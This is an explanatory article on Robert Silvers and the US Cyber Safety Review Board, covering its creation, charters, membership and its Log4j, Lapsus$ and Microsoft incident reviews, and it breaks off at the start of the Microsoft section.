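# Robert Silvers and the Founding of the Cyber Safety Review Board

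## How the board was created, and who sat on it

The Cyber Safety Review Board (the board, or CSRB) was a US advisory panel of federal officials and private experts who studied serious cyber incidents and published the lessons. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, a few months after the discovery of SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign that had reached federal agencies and large technology companies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched the board in February 2022. Robert Silvers, the department's under secretary for policy, chaired it from then until January 2025, with Heather Adkins, a security engineering executive at Google, as deputy chair. The board completed three reviews in that time and has had no members since.

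### The model from aviation

The idea for the board came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents in other kinds of transport. The NTSB determines the probable cause and recommends changes to prevent future accidents. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *General organization*, makes the agency an independent establishment of the government and allows no party more than three of the five seats. The President nominates members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The agency has about 400 employees. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, it can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena testimony and evidence. If someone disobeys, it can go to a federal district court, which may punish further refusal as contempt. It also sends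 its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no official may require it to clear them with another agency first.

That independence is weaker now than when Biden's staff were drafting. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that a President may dismiss the heads of independent agencies without cause, as *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules* (Newhouse, 2026) reported. A federal judge has since upheld President Trump's firing of Alvin Brown, an NTSB member, according to *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (Moore, 2026), an article on the conservative site RedState.

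When the NTSB explains why one aircraft crashed, every airline flying that type can fix the fault. After a hack, most of the facts usually stay with the victim, its lawyers and the investigators it hires, so other organisations running the same software may learn little. Cybersecurity policymakers had long discussed a similar board for hacking, as CyberScoop's *DHS assembles Cyber Safety Review Board to imitate fed agency* noted, before the SolarWinds campaign gave the idea momentum. Herr (2024), testifying to the Senate's homeland security committee, described the board as a response to that campaign.

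### What Biden ordered

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14028* on 12 May 2021. Most of the order concerns other subjects, such as federal contracts, encryption and software supply chains. Section 5, which is little more than a page long, directed the Secretary of Homeland Security, in consultation with the Attorney General, to establish the board under an existing power, section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Congress passed no law specifically to create the board. The Secretary could extend it every two years unless the President directed otherwise, so its survival depended on the Secretary, unlike the NTSB's.

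The board was created to review "significant cyber incidents", a term President Obama had defined five years earlier in Presidential Policy Directive 41, the *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). The directive defines such an incident as one, or a group of related ones, likely to do demonstrable harm to US national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. An exploitable vulnerability may also count as an incident under the directive, so the board could review a software flaw as well as a break-in.

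The board was to assess the attackers' activity, the vulnerabilities involved, the efforts to limit the damage and government agencies' response. Biden limited its work to incidents affecting civilian federal systems or systems outside the federal government. This limit excluded military and intelligence networks, although the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) would both have seats on the board.

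There were three ways to convene the board:

- The Secretary had to convene it after any significant cyber incident that led agencies to form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group.
- The President could call for a review at any time, acting through the national security adviser.
- The Secretary could do so at any time on the Secretary's own judgment.

Federal agencies run their joint response to a significant cyber incident through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Under Obama's directive, the Justice Department leads the response to the attackers, working through the FBI and a joint investigative task force. DHS leads technical help for the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support. Senior National Security Council committees can order a group formed, as can the Cyber Response Group, which coordinates cyber policy under them. Two or more of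 the agencies that regularly attend the Cyber Response Group can also request one. Agencies must form one when a significant incident hits infrastructure so important that a cyber incident there could reasonably be catastrophic for a region or the country. A review by the board was therefore compulsory only when agencies formed a group, which was usually a discretionary decision about how to handle the emergency. Agencies had formed a group in December 2020 to respond to SolarWinds, and Biden directed the board to review that incident first.

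People who had helped to draft the order came to think it too thin on this point. Writing in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, they conceded that pointing to the definition of a significant cyber incident gave the board too little guidance on what deserved a review, and that they should have set clearer standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the board, did eventually publish a list of factors. According to CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board*, a set of questions and answers from February 2024, officials considered:

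- how severe the incident was;
- whether it had exposed weaknesses well beyond the victim, so that there was something new to learn;
- whether others had already analysed it at length in public;
- whether a review was likely to improve security in practice.

They could also consider any other factor that put a review in the public interest, which left them about as much discretion as the order did. The public analysis factor can count against reviewing the best-known incidents.

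Biden's order called for both federal and private members. The Defense Department, the Justice Department, CISA, the NSA and the FBI would each have a representative, and the Secretary would choose others from private cybersecurity or software suppliers. Someone from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would take part when an incident affected civilian federal systems, and the Secretary could invite more people case by case. Every two years the Secretary was to designate a chair and a deputy chair from the members, one federal and one private. Either could be chair, so a Google or Verizon employee could have led the board with a civil servant as deputy.

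Section 5 required no public report. The board's advice went to the Secretary, who passed it to the President through the national security adviser, and the board had to protect any confidential information it received. CyberScoop reported that this disappointed some of the people who had argued for the board, because findings kept inside the government do little to help the next company that is attacked. The order also left the board to recommend, alongside its first findings, its own mission, criteria for private members, thresholds for taking up an incident, budget and any authorities it lacked.

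### The charters

DHS set out the board's working rules in a charter dated 21 September 2021. The public notice came more than four months later, on 3 February 2022, the day DHS announced the first members. The Associated Press reported that some supporters had criticised the department for taking so long. Biden had set no deadline for creating the board, but its first recommendations were due within 90 days of its establishment. Counted from the date of the charter, that period ended in December 2021, before DHS had announced any members.

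DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) described a body of at most 20 members that would act "in an advisory capacity only". The order had left open who would chair it, and DHS gave the role for the first two years to whoever was its under secretary for strategy, policy and plans, a post Silvers had held since August 2021. The CISA Director would appoint members in coordination with the under secretary, so the chair also had a say in who else sat on the board.

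The notice added the CISA Director to the people who could convene the board and gave DHS its own seat, separate from CISA's. DHS also went further than Biden had on publication, saying it would release the board's advice "whenever possible", with redactions where the law or sensitive information required them. This statement of intent left DHS plenty of discretion, but it partly addressed the complaint about public reporting.

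The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires outside panels that advise the government to meet in the open. The Secretary exempted the board, citing the classified material and sensitive police and business information its members would handle. Companies probably would not have described their own security failures in an open meeting, and the board could not make them attend a closed one because it lacked the NTSB's subpoena power. Because the meetings were closed, outsiders could judge the board only by the reports it released.

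Under the charter, the board decided by majority vote, and members who disagreed could write a minority report. The charter also provided for the report to be delivered unaltered, so a Secretary who disliked a finding could decline to act on it but could not rewrite it. These rules mattered because the board sat inside the department it advised and worked with that department's staff.

DHS issued a new charter in 2023 that set new quorum terms and reserved a seat for the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. The National Cyber Director had been a member from the start, but no text had reserved the place. The 2023 charter also recognised presidential privilege, a President's claim to keep certain communications confidential, over the final report. This limited what the promise of unaltered delivery could guarantee, since even an unaltered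 report might never reach the public.

The budget also rose, from $2.8 million and five staff in the first charter to $3.2 million and seven staff in the second. The NTSB has nearly 60 times as many employees, though the comparison is a little unfair, because the NTSB has to investigate every civil aviation accident and the board took up one incident at a time. The money in the first charter did not pay for a separate office. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of Inaugural Proceedings* (2023) reports that the first review, from February to July 2022, used staff and resources that CISA already had. The members asked for the structure, authorities and resources to make the board last. NTSB staff have regular work between accidents, such as tracking whether anyone has carried out past recommendations, and the drafters writing in Lawfare wanted the board's support team to have similar steady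 work.

### The members

DHS named 15 people in February 2022, five below the limit. Eight were federal officials and seven came from outside government. After the changes of May 2024 the board again had 15 members, and again eight of them were officials. The federal places went with particular jobs, so new people arrived as officials changed posts:

| Federal body | First member, February 2022 | Member after May 2024 |
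|---|---|---|
| DHS | Robert Silvers, under secretary for policy (chair) | Robert Silvers (chair) |
| CISA | David Mussington, head of infrastructure security | Eric Goldstein, head of cybersecurity |
| Defense Department | John Sherman, chief information officer | John Sherman |
| Justice Department | John Carlin, principal associate deputy attorney general | Marshall Miller, same post |
| FBI | Bryan Vorndran, assistant director, cyber division | Bryan Vorndran |
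| NSA | Rob Joyce, director of cybersecurity | David Luber, same post |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Chris Inglis, National Cyber Director | Harry Coker, Jr., same post |
| OMB | Chris DeRusha, federal chief information security officer | Chris DeRusha |

Silvers held one post, though its title appears both as "under secretary for policy" and, in the notice, as the longer "strategy, policy, and plans." DeRusha's presence departs slightly from the order, under which OMB was to join only for incidents that involved civilian federal systems.

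Of the seven private members in 2022, four worked for large companies: Adkins at Google, Kemba Walden in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, Chris Novak at Verizon's threat research centre and Wendi Whitmore at the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Katie Moussouris ran a smaller company, Luta Security. Tony Sager was at the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, and Dmitri Alperovitch chaired the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank. Alperovitch was also a co-founder and former chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, according to the roster in JD Supra. DHS had promised members from "a broad and inclusive range of industries". The private members were a strong group of security specialists, but nearly all came from technology, telecommunications and security organisations. None worked for a hospital, a bank or a power company, which have to deal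 with the consequences of flaws in other companies' products.

Jen Easterly, then the CISA Director, reappointed Silvers and Adkins for a second term on 6 May 2024, as DHS (2024) announced. Under the order this had been the Secretary's decision. Adkins had by then risen from senior director to vice president for security engineering at Google. Moussouris, Novak, Sager and Whitmore left the same day. Industrial Cyber's *DHS, CISA announce changes to Cyber Safety Review Board membership* named the four who joined:

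- Jamil Jaffer, a venture partner at Paladin Capital Group who also directed the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school;
- Chris Krebs, chief intelligence and public policy officer at the security company SentinelOne;
- Katie Nickels, senior director of intelligence operations at the security company Red Canary;
- David Luber, who took over the NSA's seat.

Joyce, whom Luber replaced, had retired from the NSA but stayed on the board as a private member. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists Joyce as the owner of Joyce Cyber LLC. It also lists Jerry Davis, founder of the firm Gryphon X, who had joined sometime between the launch and the May changes, and no longer lists Walden. Seven of the original 15 members remained, including only two of the original private members, Adkins and Alperovitch. Microsoft, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks no longer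 had an employee on the board, which left Google as the only very large technology company with one.

### The status of private members

Private members kept their jobs and served unpaid as special government employees, a legal category for private individuals who work for the government part-time under federal ethics rules. They had to be US citizens who could obtain a security clearance, and DHS could ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements. They filed detailed financial disclosure reports, took ethics training every year and had to report possible conflicts of interest.

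The private-sector members served in a personal capacity. CISA expected them to contribute their own expertise and not to represent the interests of any past or present employer, although Biden's order had called for "representatives" of suppliers. The board needed people who knew from the inside how a cloud service or a security product works, and most such people work for companies that sell one. But a finding about one company's product can help or hurt its competitors, which is a reason to ask members not to represent their employers. Even so, an engineer who serves in a personal capacity still goes back to the same employer afterwards.

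To avoid conflicts of interest, members recused themselves from a review if it examined products of their employer or a competitor, or if they had money at stake in the matter. Career ethics lawyers at DHS decided on recusals, not the chair or the other members. When a conflict affected only part of a review, the member could stay out of that part and work on the rest.

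## How Silvers explained the board's purpose

Silvers kept making the case for the board long after he left it. He argued that companies study their own security failures but rarely share what they find. He thought they would speak more freely to a body that could not fine or prosecute them. He also thought that officials and industry experts would understand an incident better together than separately, and that companies and agencies would act on their findings once these were public.

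Each of these claims is plausible, but two of them are in tension, because a company that speaks freely to the board takes a risk if the board may then publish a harsh account of what it heard. Silvers could make both claims without much trouble in 2022, when the first review concerned a flaw in free software. By 2024 he had to defend the board for publicly faulting Microsoft.

### The launch and the first webinar

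At the launch on 3 February 2022, DHS said the board's purpose was to identify and share lessons that would improve national cybersecurity, according to Security Magazine's *DHS launches first Cyber Safety Review Board*. Easterly, who had spent two decades in the Army, compared its work to the Army's after-action reviews, which cover successes as well as failures. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, said the board would "ask the hard questions".

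Three weeks later, on 24 February, Silvers and Adkins took questions for an hour in a webinar, Black Hat's *Inside the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022). Black Hat runs security conferences, and its founder, Jeff Moss, interviewed the pair. Moss also sat on a council that advised the Secretary of Homeland Security, so the setting was friendly.

Silvers said companies review their incidents but generally keep the results to themselves, according to McLellan (2022), whose blog post *Black Hat* paraphrases the session. Moss suggested that a company may have legal reasons not to look too deeply into its own failure, and thought the same finding carries more weight from an independent body than from the manufacturer.

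Silvers then asked why a company would volunteer to talk to an organisation it had never dealt with. According to FCW's *Cyber Safety Review Board will start with Log4j report* (2022), he answered that the board was "totally forward-looking" and would follow the principle of "blameless post-mortems". It had "no authority to regulate", could not issue fines, and was not a criminal investigator "or any investigative body at all". Companies could also speak under the confidentiality protections in Biden's order, which he expected to help win their cooperation.

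Software engineers use "blameless post-mortem" for a review that looks for faults in systems and procedures without punishing whoever made the mistake. The reasoning is that people who fear punishment leave things out. Silvers applied the idea to companies instead of employees. According to McLellan, he also told companies that the board's purpose was to make recommendations, not to hold anyone accountable.

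Silvers saw the board's mixed membership as a strength, even when it led to disagreement. FCW reported that he wanted the members to reach consensus where they could and to note their differences in the reports where they could not. The members knew both technology and policy, so he thought they could recommend both technical fixes and changes in the law.

Moss asked how anyone would know whether the board had succeeded. Silvers said he would look at how many people took up its recommendations. His model was the 2020 report of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to propose a national cyber strategy. That is a practical test for an advisory body, though it doesn't measure whether fewer attacks succeed.

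### What the Log4j review proved

The board's first review covered a serious flaw that researchers had found in late 2021 in Log4j, free logging software built into many products. The board published its report in July 2022, and Silvers and Adkins discussed it at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas on 10 August. "I believe that the first review proved this concept," Silvers said, according to SC Media's *DHS official says Log4j 'proved concept' behind cyber review board*. He said nobody thought the board was the wrong idea and predicted that it would become "an enduring institution". He also committed the board to publishing versions of its future reports.

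At the same session he called the board a collaboration for "authoritative fact finding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Cyber Safety Review Board Outlines Log4j Lessons*. He said that before the board existed, nobody had the job of impartially bringing companies and security researchers together and writing an authoritative account of what had happened.

In Las Vegas, Moss asked Silvers once whether the board would ever investigate SolarWinds, the incident Biden had told it to review first, and reporters asked twice more. Each time Silvers said much the same thing, that DHS and the White House had together judged Log4j the best use of the board when it launched because the flaw was fresh and its effects were very wide. He did not say whether a SolarWinds review would follow or explain why the board could not do one next.

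Two months later, Silvers and Adkins again called the Log4j review a successful "proof of concept" in a joint message for the Cyber Safety Review Board's October 2022 report on its first proceedings. More than 80 companies had responded to the board's requests. In April 2023 Silvers cited as evidence of trust that the Apache foundation, which maintains Log4j, and representatives of the Chinese government had appeared before the board, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*.

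The October report described the limits of that evidence more openly. Some organisations had refused to provide some or all of what the board asked for. The members wrote that, in retrospect, Log4j had been an "easy" review for winning cooperation, because the flaw affected thousands of organisations and few of them were under investigation for their part in it. They expected more trouble with an incident at a single company, which might have reasons to keep quiet. The review proved that busy people from government and industry could produce a public report together within a few months, but it provided much less evidence about whether a company would be candid about its own mistakes.

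### Adkins's emphasis

Adkins agreed with Silvers that the board was needed, but she talked more like an engineer and was more interested in how a technology becomes safe over decades. Silvers usually talked about the institution, including why companies should cooperate with it, whether people would follow its advice, and how to make it last.

In her launch statement she said that a major incident "impacts all of us" and that the reviews would cut across organisations and industries. At the February webinar she compared digital technology with transport. FCW reported her saying that "this is going to be a forever thing" and that the country needed a national view of how the technology fails. According to McLellan's notes, she cited the arrival of cars and the change from propellers to jets. She said that cars had simple seat belts long before they had three-point harnesses and airbags, and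 that nobody yet knows what the equivalents are for software. She also said that software differs from aircraft because one person anywhere can write code that millions of people end up using.

She was also firmer than Silvers about not singling out individual companies. According to the same notes, she wanted to analyse incidents without finger-pointing. She said the SolarWinds attackers could have got in through many other companies' software, so the focus should not be on what one company had done wrong.

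That July, Adkins and Dmitri Alperovitch discussed why the board had begun with the Log4j flaw, how it had investigated and what it recommended in a podcast by Patja, Wittes and colleagues (2022), *Adkins and Alperovitch Talk About the Cyber Safety Review Board and Log4j*. In Las Vegas two weeks later, Adkins answered the SolarWinds question differently from Silvers. SC Media reported her saying that many of these events "start to look the same" and that the Log4j review had covered much of what a SolarWinds review would have raised about building secure software. She said footnotes in the Log4j report marked the findings that applied to both.

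Her answer is reasonable for advice on how to write software. It works less well for the history of SolarWinds, because a review of a different flaw could not explain how the attackers got in or why so many agencies missed them.

She was also more willing to ask whether the board had the right format. In April 2023, at the RSA Conference, a large security gathering in San Francisco, she said she wanted to ask the security community whether it needed more reviews, fewer reviews or bigger ones. In the same session, Silvers pressed for a law that would make the board permanent.

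### Faulting Microsoft

In April 2024 the board published its report on a Chinese espionage group's 2023 breach of Microsoft's email service. Silvers gave his fullest public defence of the board on 22 May, when he discussed the report with Stephanie Pell, a senior editor at Lawfare, in *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024).

Silvers began by arguing that the board filled a gap in how cyber incidents were investigated. After a serious incident, the victim, the police or a regulator may investigate, but each does so for a "relatively narrow" purpose, and none tries to find out what everyone else could learn.

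He then gave a better argument for the board's reach than he could have made in 2022. Its members had questioned at least four large cloud companies besides Microsoft about security measures they do not normally disclose. The board could therefore compare Microsoft with its competitors and publicly describe good practice. No single company could have done this, because its rivals would hardly have opened their systems to it.

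The private members also saw classified material in secure government rooms when a review required it, and the NSA's seat gave the board access to relevant intelligence. But Silvers said the vast majority of what the board considered in its first three reviews was unclassified. The officials' access to secrets therefore probably helped the board less than their ability to get companies to answer questions.

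Silvers pointed to Microsoft's response as evidence that public findings change behaviour. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, had told all staff that security came before new features and would affect senior executives' pay. The company had agreed to carry out every recommendation. The report was probably not the only cause, since Microsoft also had to reassure customers after the break-in, but the company's plan addressed the recommendations one by one.

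Silvers also announced a new way to put pressure on cloud companies. CISA would assess them every year against the board's recommended practices and publish the results. Taking part would be voluntary, but CISA would name any company that refused to provide information.

In the February 2022 webinar, Silvers had said that the board was not an investigative body of any kind. Now he spoke of "every case where we're doing an investigation". He had also promised blameless post-mortems, but now he said that a series of security failures at Microsoft had allowed a preventable break-in. The board had even recommended that Nadella hold senior leaders accountable. It still could not fine or prosecute anyone, and Silvers still wanted the discussion to move quickly to recommendations. But a company would have had good reason to feel misled if it had taken "blameless" to mean that the board would not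 blame it.

When Pell remarked on the strong language, Silvers replied that the board was always direct: "We call balls and strikes on this board." He said this case deserved it because other cloud companies had learned from the same group's earlier attacks and built defences that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had also published a likely explanation for the break-in in September 2023, told the board in November that it was inaccurate, and corrected it only the following March, after repeated questions. In the meantime, customers could have believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. For Silvers, this raised questions about the company's security culture.

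These are good reasons for criticising Microsoft, and they help to explain the change, though he never put it that way. With Log4j, there was no single company that the board could sensibly have faulted. Microsoft's decisions were a large part of what had gone wrong in its case, and other companies would have learned very little from a report that left those decisions out. The promise of 2022 was the weaker part of his case, since he had made it in general terms before the board had reviewed any one company's conduct. Adkins, who had spoken most clearly against finger-pointing, took no part in the Microsoft review because Google competes with Microsoft.

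### The request to Congress

The Microsoft report also affected his case for a permanent board. On 9 September 2024 he spoke at *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He asked Congress to establish the board in law and fund it, because each review required interviews with many companies and experts. Federal News Network reported that DHS also wanted members to be able to open reviews themselves, which Silvers said would create a "norm of independence". Until then, he had mostly presented the board as a partnership between government and industry.

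Silvers justified having industry members on the board by saying that officials have the tools and legal authority to defend networks, while people from companies know how an attack unfolds in practice and can write advice that other defenders will use.

Silvers himself raised the question of whether companies would still cooperate after seeing what had happened to Microsoft. "I don't know," he said. "We're going to find out." He hoped they would, because the board had treated everyone fairly and nobody had disputed the substance of its findings. He praised Microsoft for participating fully, and had told Pell in May that it answered every question. Microsoft's example shows that a company can be candid with the board even when the result may embarrass it, but the next company might not be, having read the report. The board never completed another review, so the question remained unanswered.

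Silvers wanted a limited subpoena power for companies that refused to cooperate. In April 2023 he had compared it to the NTSB's, which he said the agency "almost never uses" because people cooperate anyway. They may cooperate partly because they know the NTSB can compel them. If so, the comparison supports his request but undercuts his earlier argument that a body with no powers would get more out of companies. He also said at the think tank that the board had not yet needed to compel anyone. Four months earlier, he had told Pell that some victim companies in a previous review had refused to cooperate. The board had managed without their information, but that doesn't show it didn't need it.

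Silvers had called the board an enduring institution, and he told Pell that he expected support from both parties. Congress had still not passed a law when DHS dismissed all the board's members in January 2025.

### Independent reviews and AI

Silvers now chairs the national security practice at the law firm Ropes & Gray. In November 2026 he commented in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), a Newsweek article about a run of failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations. He said it was "critical to examine serious cyber incidents independently" so that others could learn from them. He added that AI was making attacks faster and more severe, which made the need for such reviews "stronger than ever". He praised a bill from Representatives Ritchie Torres and Morgan Luttrell that would require the reviews.

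He had been less sure about AI while in office. In State of the Net's *Fireside Chat with Under Secretary Robert Silvers* (2024), recorded that February at a technology policy conference, he said it was not yet clear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. He saw more promising use by defenders at the time, but called this a snapshot. He also said that DHS was modelling a new Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board on the "very successful" Cyber Safety Review Board. The new board was to advise on the safe use of AI, with the Secretary as chair, so it borrowed the older board's mix of officials and outsiders more than its practice of studying incidents.

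If attacks do come faster, more organisations are likely to meet the same method before anyone has explained it to them, so a public account would be more useful if it came quickly. The Log4j review took about four and a half months, and its members thought 120 days was a sensible target for later reviews.

The failures in Hanson's article fit Silvers's oldest argument better than his newest, since officials had not tied any of them to hackers. Microsoft published a preliminary account of its outage. The aviation agency had linked the aviation problems to a contractor's router work and was investigating with that contractor. No federal agency had published an account that examined the failures together.

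## What the three reviews under Silvers found

The board finished three reviews in just over two years, covering a flaw in free software, a loose group of extortionists and a Chinese break-in at Microsoft. These reviews are the best evidence on whether the board worked. It explained well what had gone wrong, but it is much harder to find changes that would not have happened without it, except perhaps at Microsoft.

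### Log4j

Log4j keeps a record, or log, of what another program is doing. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a feature with a serious flaw, which a member of the public had written to make storing and retrieving data easier. An attacker who could get a program to log a specially written line of text could make that program fetch and run the attacker's code.

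According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, on 24 November 2021. Someone else made it public before Apache had released a fix, so defenders had to rush to protect their systems before attackers exploited it. Many organisations did not know where they were running Log4j, because it has no customer list and is often built into other products. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks.

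The board heard from nearly 80 organisations and individuals and published its report on the Log4j flaw in July 2022. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw, and it found that attackers had exploited it less than many experts had predicted. The board was cautious about this finding because nobody collects reliable figures on exploitation and many organisations do not track it themselves. It called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to stay in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

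The board also looked into press reports that China had punished Alibaba for telling Apache about the flaw. Chinese officials sent the board a statement but did not answer its question about a punishment. China requires companies to report software flaws to the government, and the board worried that officials there could learn of serious ones before anyone had fixed them.

Many of the 19 recommendations repeated what security specialists already advised, such as keeping an accurate inventory of software and having a written plan for new flaws. The summary in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Review* lists five of them under the heading "Drive Existing Best Practices". In more ambitious recommendations, the board wanted universities to include security in every computer science degree, and companies and the government to put more money into the volunteer projects they depend on. Four recommendations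 only asked someone to explore, examine or study an idea, so it is hard to say what carrying them out would mean.

The board later listed the effects of its work in its *2023 Year in Review* (2024). For Log4j, it listed a White House recommendation to make software manufacturers responsible for insecure products, a CISA plan for using open source software safely in government, and a finding by the internet company Cloudflare that attackers were still targeting Log4j in 2023. The Cloudflare finding supports the board's prediction, but it isn't an effect of the board's work. The two policies fit the board's advice, but the list gives no evidence that officials adopted them because of the board.

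A smaller change is easier to connect to the review. In August 2022 Silvers told reporters that DHS was following up by letting its technical staff spend some working hours maintaining open source projects, SC Media reported. Silvers was a senior official at DHS, so the change is weak evidence that anyone else took the advice.

### Why the board never reviewed SolarWinds

Biden had told the board to begin with SolarWinds, a campaign in which Russian hackers broke into at least nine federal agencies, including DHS, and about 100 companies and other organisations. The non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported in July 2024 that Mayorkas and Easterly gave the board Log4j instead. Silvers called Log4j "a perfect use case" for a first review and said the White House had agreed.

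In July 2022, Silvers told reporters, "We have fully complied with the executive order." At the Black Hat conference the following month, he avoided saying whether a SolarWinds review would follow, and Adkins said Log4j was probably one of the most impactful security events she could remember, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

Putting Log4j first was reasonable because the flaw had been public for only about two months when the board launched, and organisations everywhere were still trying to repair it. But that doesn't explain why the board also left SolarWinds out of its second and third reviews. By 2024 Silvers was giving another reason, telling ProPublica that DHS had decided a separate review was unnecessary because government and industry had already "closely studied" the attack. He said he wanted the board to take cases where there was still a lot to learn.

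ProPublica's own reporting shows that there was at least one important thing left to learn about SolarWinds. It found that Microsoft had known for a long time about a flaw that the Russian hackers later used, and had refused to fix it. Microsoft did not dispute the whistleblower's account of this, though it stressed its commitment to security. None of the existing SolarWinds reports had identified or interviewed the whistleblower. A board that could question Microsoft privately might have learned about the refusal.

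Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, feared that the board had avoided SolarWinds because a review would have had to document "serious negligence by the U.S. government", whose defences had failed to detect the attack. Wyden offered no direct evidence, and Silvers said the subject had already been covered. Still, eight of the board's 15 members were federal officials, and DHS was among the attack's victims.

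The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, changed its mind about whether the board had obeyed the order. In a draft report, GAO found that it had not and recommended that DHS direct the board to review SolarWinds. DHS objected that references to SolarWinds in the Log4j report, together with earlier research by CISA, had met the "intent" of the order. It also called the order's 90-day deadline "unachievable" and said a new review would duplicate earlier work.

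GAO gave way in the final version of its report, *Cybersecurity* (2024), which counts the SolarWinds requirement as fully implemented. It accepted the Log4j report and a 2021 review by the National Security Council in place of a board review of SolarWinds. The Log4j report mentions SolarWinds once outside the footnotes. The council has not published its review, and GAO had not seen it but had interviewed people who worked on it.

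Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a secret report could not replace a detailed public account. GAO stood by its decision. Biden's order had not required a public report, so the secrecy alone does not make that decision wrong. But the order did require the board to carry out the review, and the council's review was not the board's work, so GAO's first answer was better than its second.

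Tarah Wheeler, a security executive who had helped write a Harvard report on how such a board should work, was one of the most persistent critics. In *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, she called the Log4j report "clear and helpful" but wanted the board to investigate earlier incidents that had done more damage.

GAO also looked at whether CISA had acted on the board's October 2022 advice about how the board should operate. The advice included adopting formal procedures for reviewing classified material and for interviewing possible members. CISA officials said they had made progress but gave GAO no evidence of it. By November 2024, CISA had made the Office of the National Cyber Director a standing member of the board and planned to finish the rest in December, but GAO still listed its recommendation as open. DHS dismissed the board's members in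 January 2025.

### Lapsus$ and the phone companies

The second review covered Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. Its victims included Okta, Samsung, Ubisoft, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to CPO Magazine. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes eight to ten known members, mostly in Britain and Brazil, some of them teenagers. They stole source code, demanded money but rarely followed up, and ran polls on the messaging app Telegram about whom to attack next.

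Many companies ask employees for a one-time code as well as a password, and often send the code by text message. Lapsus$ and similar groups intercepted these codes by "SIM swapping". A SIM is the card, physical or virtual, that identifies a phone to the mobile network. The attacker persuades or bribes someone at a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone, which then receives the codes. The groups also bought stolen passwords, tricked employees into letting them in, and posed as police to send fake emergency requests for personal information.

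DHS released the report on 10 August 2023, according to the law blog Workplace Privacy Report. The board had consulted nearly 40 organisations and individuals, about half as many as for the Log4j review. Some victims declined to take part. The board named victims only if they agreed or if the attack on them was already public.

The main finding was that login codes sent by text message or voice call are too weak for most organisations. Companies held up better if they used an app or a physical token for the second login step, or if they spotted suspicious account activity quickly. Among its ten recommendations, the board urged organisations to move to logins that need no password, and to hold their outsourcing companies to the same security standards as themselves. It also asked Congress to consider paying for programmes that steer young hackers away from crime, as Britain and the Netherlands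 had begun to do.

One recommendation was for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, and the Federal Trade Commission to do more about SIM swapping. On 15 November 2023 the FCC adopted rules requiring phone companies to check a customer's identity securely before moving a number, tell the customer about any request to move it, and let customers lock their accounts (FCC, *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud*, 2023).

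When the FCC adopted the rules, its chairwoman named the board's report. In *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, Rosenworcel (2023) said the board had recommended action to "cut off these scams" and added, "That is exactly what we do today." The FCC (2023) went further in a press release on 11 December, saying the board's review had "prompted FCC action". The release listed press contacts for both DHS and the FCC.

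The board probably added some urgency and a vivid example to the FCC's work on the rules, but "prompted" is too strong because that work was already under way. The FCC (2021) had proposed the rules on 30 September 2021, four months before DHS announced the board's first members. The commission set up a privacy task force in June 2023, and the task force's first action was to announce that a draft was circulating, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023). Rosenworcel also cited FBI figures and a growing number of customer complaints. The board has a closer link to the warning that the December press release announced, in which the FCC reminded phone companies of their duties and threatened enforcement.

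The rules were also slow to take effect. In July 2024 the FCC told phone companies they would not have to comply with any of them until the White House budget office finished a paperwork review, according to Telecommunications Law Professionals' *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). The FCC expected approval in late November at the earliest. Also in July, ProPublica published an interview in which Silvers gave the rules, a real change in policy but not yet in effect, as an example of the "tangible impacts" of the board's work.

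The Cyber Safety Review Board also claimed that this review had other effects, including guidance on secure logins that CISA and the NSA issued in October 2023. It noted that hackers had used similar methods against the casino companies Caesars and MGM that September. Those attacks suggest that the board had picked an important problem. They came only a month after the report, too soon for most companies to have changed how their employees log in.

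### The break-in at Microsoft

Mayorkas announced the third review on 11 August 2023, the day after DHS released the Lapsus$ report. The board interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft and several of its competitors. The report is dated 20 March 2024, and DHS published it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

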